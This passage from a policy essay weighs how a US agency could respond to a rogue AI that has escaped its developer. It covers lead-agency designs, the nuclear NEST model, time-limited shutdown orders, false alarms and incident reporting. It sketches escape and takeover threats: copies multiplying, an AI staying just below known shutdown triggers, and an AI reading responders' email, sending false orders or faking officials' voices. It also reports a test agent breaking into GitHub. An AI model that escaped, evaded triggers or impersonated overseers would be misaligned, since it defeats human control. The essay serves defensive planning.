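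| First week | The agency hunts for other copies, checks its own work and decides when the model may restart. | The FBI and CISA clear hacked computers. A partner checks the shutdown before the lead agency allows a restart. | The department inspects the developer and decides on the restart. The FBI and CISA clear hacked computers under their own rules. |

The first hour looks much the same in all three columns, because it consists of an order and a few phone calls. For the first shutdown, the choice of design therefore matters less than whether someone with the power to order it is awake. The designs differ more from the first day onwards, when responders have to enter buildings, trace money and reach machines abroad.

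A single agency wouldn't lose time asking others for help, and nobody could claim afterwards that the job belonged to somebody else. But it would need detectives, a forensic laboratory and military hackers for an emergency that might come once in several years. It would have to leave them idle between emergencies or take them from the FBI and Cyber Command, which need them every day. Congress tried a merger on this scale after the attacks of September 2001, combining all or part of 22 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. Most of them moved in March 2003, about 18 months after the attacks, and Congress left out the FBI and the CIA.

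A lead agency could use people who already do this work, but it would depend on them to take part. The Super Intelligence Force shows how coordination can go wrong. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the force has split its work among three committees. The Pentagon's technology chief runs the one on reporting and response, and the head of the government's personnel office runs the one on critical infrastructure. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussion of the force, and experts warned that without CISA, the force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. The force makes policy and doesn't run emergencies, but an emergency plan could easily leave out a necessary agency in the same way.

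The force is also temporary, and Representative Lori Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CISA and the NSA jointly listed ten practices for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting. The practices are voluntary, but agencies that can agree on advice for others could presumably also write a plan for themselves, with the FBI and Cyber Command. The plan should specify which FBI office applies for the warrants, how soon Cyber Command has to answer, and who takes over if the lead agency is unreachable. Britain's system of lead departments already works roughly like this, so its government mainly has to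 choose which department leads.

A new department's knowledge of the developers would be an advantage over both other designs, but that knowledge would be weakest in the department's first years. A much smaller new body might be worth having sooner. Wasil and colleagues propose a unit that would forecast dangerous abilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. It could be part of the lead agency and supply the specialist on the phone.

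### What the nuclear emergency teams can teach

In nuclear emergencies, the United States already has scientists from one department support responders from others. The Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), part of the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), searches for nuclear devices, helps to disarm them and measures radiation after accidents.

The government created NEST six months after a failed response to a nuclear threat, according to WGCU's *Meet America's secret team of nuclear first responders* (2024), which carries an NPR report. In 1974 somebody calling himself "Captain Midnight" threatened to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston unless he received $200,000. Scientists from the weapons laboratories rushed to a nearby airbase, but they never entered the city because of missed flights and faulty equipment. The threat was a hoax. The country had the right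 experts but no practised way of getting them to the police, and its AI testers are in much the same position today.

**Staffing.** Most of NEST's members have other jobs, mainly in the national laboratories, and some of its groups are on call day and night. Its regional branch has about 305 members and usually sends teams of eight, according to NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2024). A team is ready to leave within two hours during the working day and within four hours at other times. CAISI's entire staff is too small to fill four teams of eight.

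**Drills and call-outs.** The regional teams train with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department. NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)* also describes a yearly exercise on nuclear weapons accidents. Members also get practice at large public events. According to NNSA's *NEST* (2026), they watched for radiation at the football World Cup in 11 American cities in summer 2026.

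About once a week, NEST gets a question from local responders or sends a team to investigate something unexplained. One team investigated a radioactive puddle in a fast-food car park, which was urine from a person with a medical isotope in their body. Calls like this take few resources, give the team practice, and get the police used to asking for help early. An AI team could similarly handle small incidents, such as agents filing visa applications, rather than wait for a catastrophe.

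NEST advises the agency in charge and does not replace it. An older NNSA fact sheet describes a team that joins a response led by the FBI at home or the State Department abroad, with a senior energy official to coordinate. NEST also helps train and equip FBI teams in American cities to deal with a device without waiting for the scientists. The equivalent for AI would be FBI cyber squads near the main clusters of data centres, trained to record a server's memory and recognise a model's weights.

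NEST also runs a centre that gives the lead agency one checked set of radiation measurements. A response to a rogue AI would need something similar, because several cloud providers might report conflicting counts of the AI's copies.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several places. Nuclear weapons scientists mostly work for government-owned laboratories, while the people who understand the newest AI models mostly work for the companies that built them, perhaps including the company whose model has escaped. The proposed BRIDGE AI Act would let CISA test a programme for bringing in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. That could start a reserve if the specialists also agreed to be on call at night. The government would need rules on when engineers may work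 on a rival's model or their own employer's.

Radioactive material also gives off a signal that detectors can pick up from a helicopter, and it does not multiply. During the four hours the team needs to get ready to leave, the number of copies of a rogue AI would grow by about 12 per cent if it doubled every day, or to 16 times as many if it doubled every hour. Model specialists should therefore start helping remotely within minutes, and travel only when somebody has to inspect a machine in person.

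No terrorist is known to have built a nuclear bomb, so NEST has apparently never had to disarm one. Its record shows that part-time experts can stay ready for decades and work well with police, but it is much weaker evidence that the same arrangement would succeed against an opponent that adapts.

### False alarms

The agency will probably face many more false alarms than real emergencies. Suppose it examines 1,000 worrying reports a year and one of them concerns a real rogue AI. If its analysts wrongly confirm 1 per cent of the harmless reports, they will declare about ten false emergencies for each real one.

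Officials and politicians can easily misread an outage. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a letter of 18 November in which two senators listed among recent incidents a rogue AI disrupting banking services. It is unclear whether they meant that month's software fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary had already attributed the month's outages to technical faults.

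A mistaken shutdown could do a lot of damage, because hospitals, banks and other companies build AI models into their software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the software's seller or the customer's technology chief should trigger the shutdown. In an emergency order, it should be whoever can stop the machines fastest. Customers should know beforehand that a shutdown may happen, so they can prepare a fallback.

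A time limit would make mistakes much cheaper. Suppose stopping a service costs its users $2 million an hour, and one confirmed alarm in 11 is real. A day-long stop would cost $48 million, so to be worthwhile it would have to prevent at least $528 million of damage in the real case. A four-hour stop would have to prevent only $88 million. If four hours are enough to find out whether the alarm is real, the first order should last about that long and then lapse unless somebody extends it.

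Written triggers would also help, because officials would not have to invent a standard during an emergency. American stock markets pause for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent in a day, under a rule that everyone knows in advance. Gruetzemacher argues that governments could introduce similar automatic cut-offs for AI now with little political difficulty, but considers them generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, where a false alarm would be disastrous.

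Loss of control is harder to measure than a share index. A usable trigger might be a developer's report that a model's weights have left its network without permission, or evidence that an agent is renting servers that no person takes responsibility for. An AI that knew the triggers could try to stay just below them, so the duty officer also needs some freedom to act outside the list. Orders issued outside the list should last for less time and need a second opinion sooner.

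Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, worries that companies will feel less responsible for their agents if they expect somebody else to shut the agents down. He wants companies to limit what each agent may do, name the people who answer for it, and treat a shutdown as the last resort. This is good advice for companies, and a law could require those limits alongside a kill switch. But treating shutdown as the last resort is a poor rule for an emergency agency, because once a model has escaped, a short early shutdown may be the mildest measure that works.

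### Political misuse

Critics fear that a government would use a kill switch against companies it disliked, and this concern applies to whichever agency holds the power. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that security measures for AI should spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. A lead agency with partners fits this better than a single agency with all the powers, because several bodies would see the evidence.

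Requiring a second official's consent would catch honest mistakes and some abuses. But this requirement would offer little protection if the president wanted the shutdown, because the president can dismiss both officials. A judge is the first person in the process whom the president cannot dismiss, but a judge may take a day or more to decide.

Surveillance law has dealt with the same problem by letting officials act first and seek approval afterwards. The US attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent and then has seven days to apply to a special court. In Britain a minister can issue an urgent interception warrant, and a senior judge has to approve or cancel it within three working days. Shutdown orders could work the same way. The duty officer's order would last four hours, a second official's consent would extend it to three days, and only a judge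 could extend it further. An order would end automatically if nobody renewed it, and that rule matters more than the exact time limits.

Congress could also require the government to publish an account of each order once the danger had passed. It could pay compensation if a court found that officials had no reasonable grounds for an order, which would give the government a reason to be careful and make companies less afraid to obey.

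O'Grady (2026) objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* that mandatory kill switches would be a security weakness. The Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s, encrypted telephone calls, and the government would have kept copies of the keys. Under Lieu's bill, the company keeps the switch and the government sends an order. The comparison would be fair if the agency could instead stop a company's models remotely. Lawmakers should leave the switches with the companies, so that nobody can shut down several companies by breaking into one agency. Each company would still have to protect its own switch, for example by requiring two employees to use it together.

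### Would companies hide incidents?

Any lead agency would face the same problem as the UK institute, because companies are less open with a body that can punish them. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with AI companies, but he has also said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It would be difficult for one office to police the companies and also have candid dialogue with them.

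American aviation has separated reporting from punishment since the 1970s. Pilots who make a mistake can report it confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version would need a deadline of hours, and the first report would have to reach the duty officer immediately. A company that reported a late discovery or an honest mistake would avoid a penalty for it, but a company that concealed an escape would face the full penalty.

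The U.S. House of Representatives bill contains a weaker form of this. When setting a penalty, the homeland security secretary would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation and tried in good faith to comply. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption should make companies more willing to report, but would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a politically motivated order. Publishing a summary of each case after a delay would reduce this conflict between encouraging reports and allowing outside scrutiny.

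The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would go further in separating investigation from punishment. Its National Cyber and AI Investigations Board would look for the causes of major incidents but could not enforce rules, and according to ExecutiveGov, nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. The board would be useful after an emergency, but someone still has to be able to give orders to a reluctant company during one. The lead agency should have that power and leave penalties to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. Companies would still fear losing customers and investors, so the government would still need inspectors and protection for employees who speak up.

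### An agency with AI agents of its own

The agency that polices rogue AI may cause an incident itself. In 2026 an AI agent broke into GitHub, a site where programmers store code, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute was testing tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it ran the operation, so Martin holds it responsible in *Control ownership perspective*. He praises it for saying so openly.

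The incident doesn't show that the institute is unusually careless. Leicht points out that the worst risks currently seem to come from the most safety-conscious organisations, because they have access to the most capable models. But an agency with such access has reasons to play down its own mistakes and might hesitate to stop a model that its staff rely on.

The military has the same problem on a larger scale. The officer who can order classified systems disconnected also leads Cyber Command. If one of Cyber Command's AI agents escaped, he would be judging his own staff.

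Another body should therefore be able to order the agency's own systems shut down, and outsiders should investigate its incidents. The board in the ROOT CAUSE Act could investigate incidents at most agencies, but it would be part of CISA, so it would not be independent if CISA became the lead agency.

### If the AI has reached the responders

A rogue AI that had broken into the agency's email could read its plans and send false orders. By imitating an official's voice, it might persuade a cloud provider to stop the servers the responders depend on, or to restart a model they had just shut down.

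The basic safeguard is to keep contact lists and codes off the network. The agency and each major company could hold printed lists and sealed code cards, and staff would act on an order only after calling back on a printed number and exchanging a code. CISA already coordinates shortwave radio stations for emergencies when telephones fail. Anyone can listen to shortwave, so the codes would matter there too. For the most sensitive decisions, officials may have to meet in person.

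They also need a rule for when nobody can reach the people in charge. Gruetzemacher suggests that, in the most extreme cases, protocols might then default to shutting down critical infrastructure. This seems too dangerous as a general rule, because a storm or an ordinary telephone failure could cause a national blackout. Under a narrower and more reasonable default, a developer that had confirmed an escape but could not reach the agency within an hour would isolate the affected machines and wait. A partner in another building, on a separate network, would take over the agency's powers until the agency could be reached again.

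The agency could test all of this by running the first hour of a drill with its email and ordinary telephones switched off.
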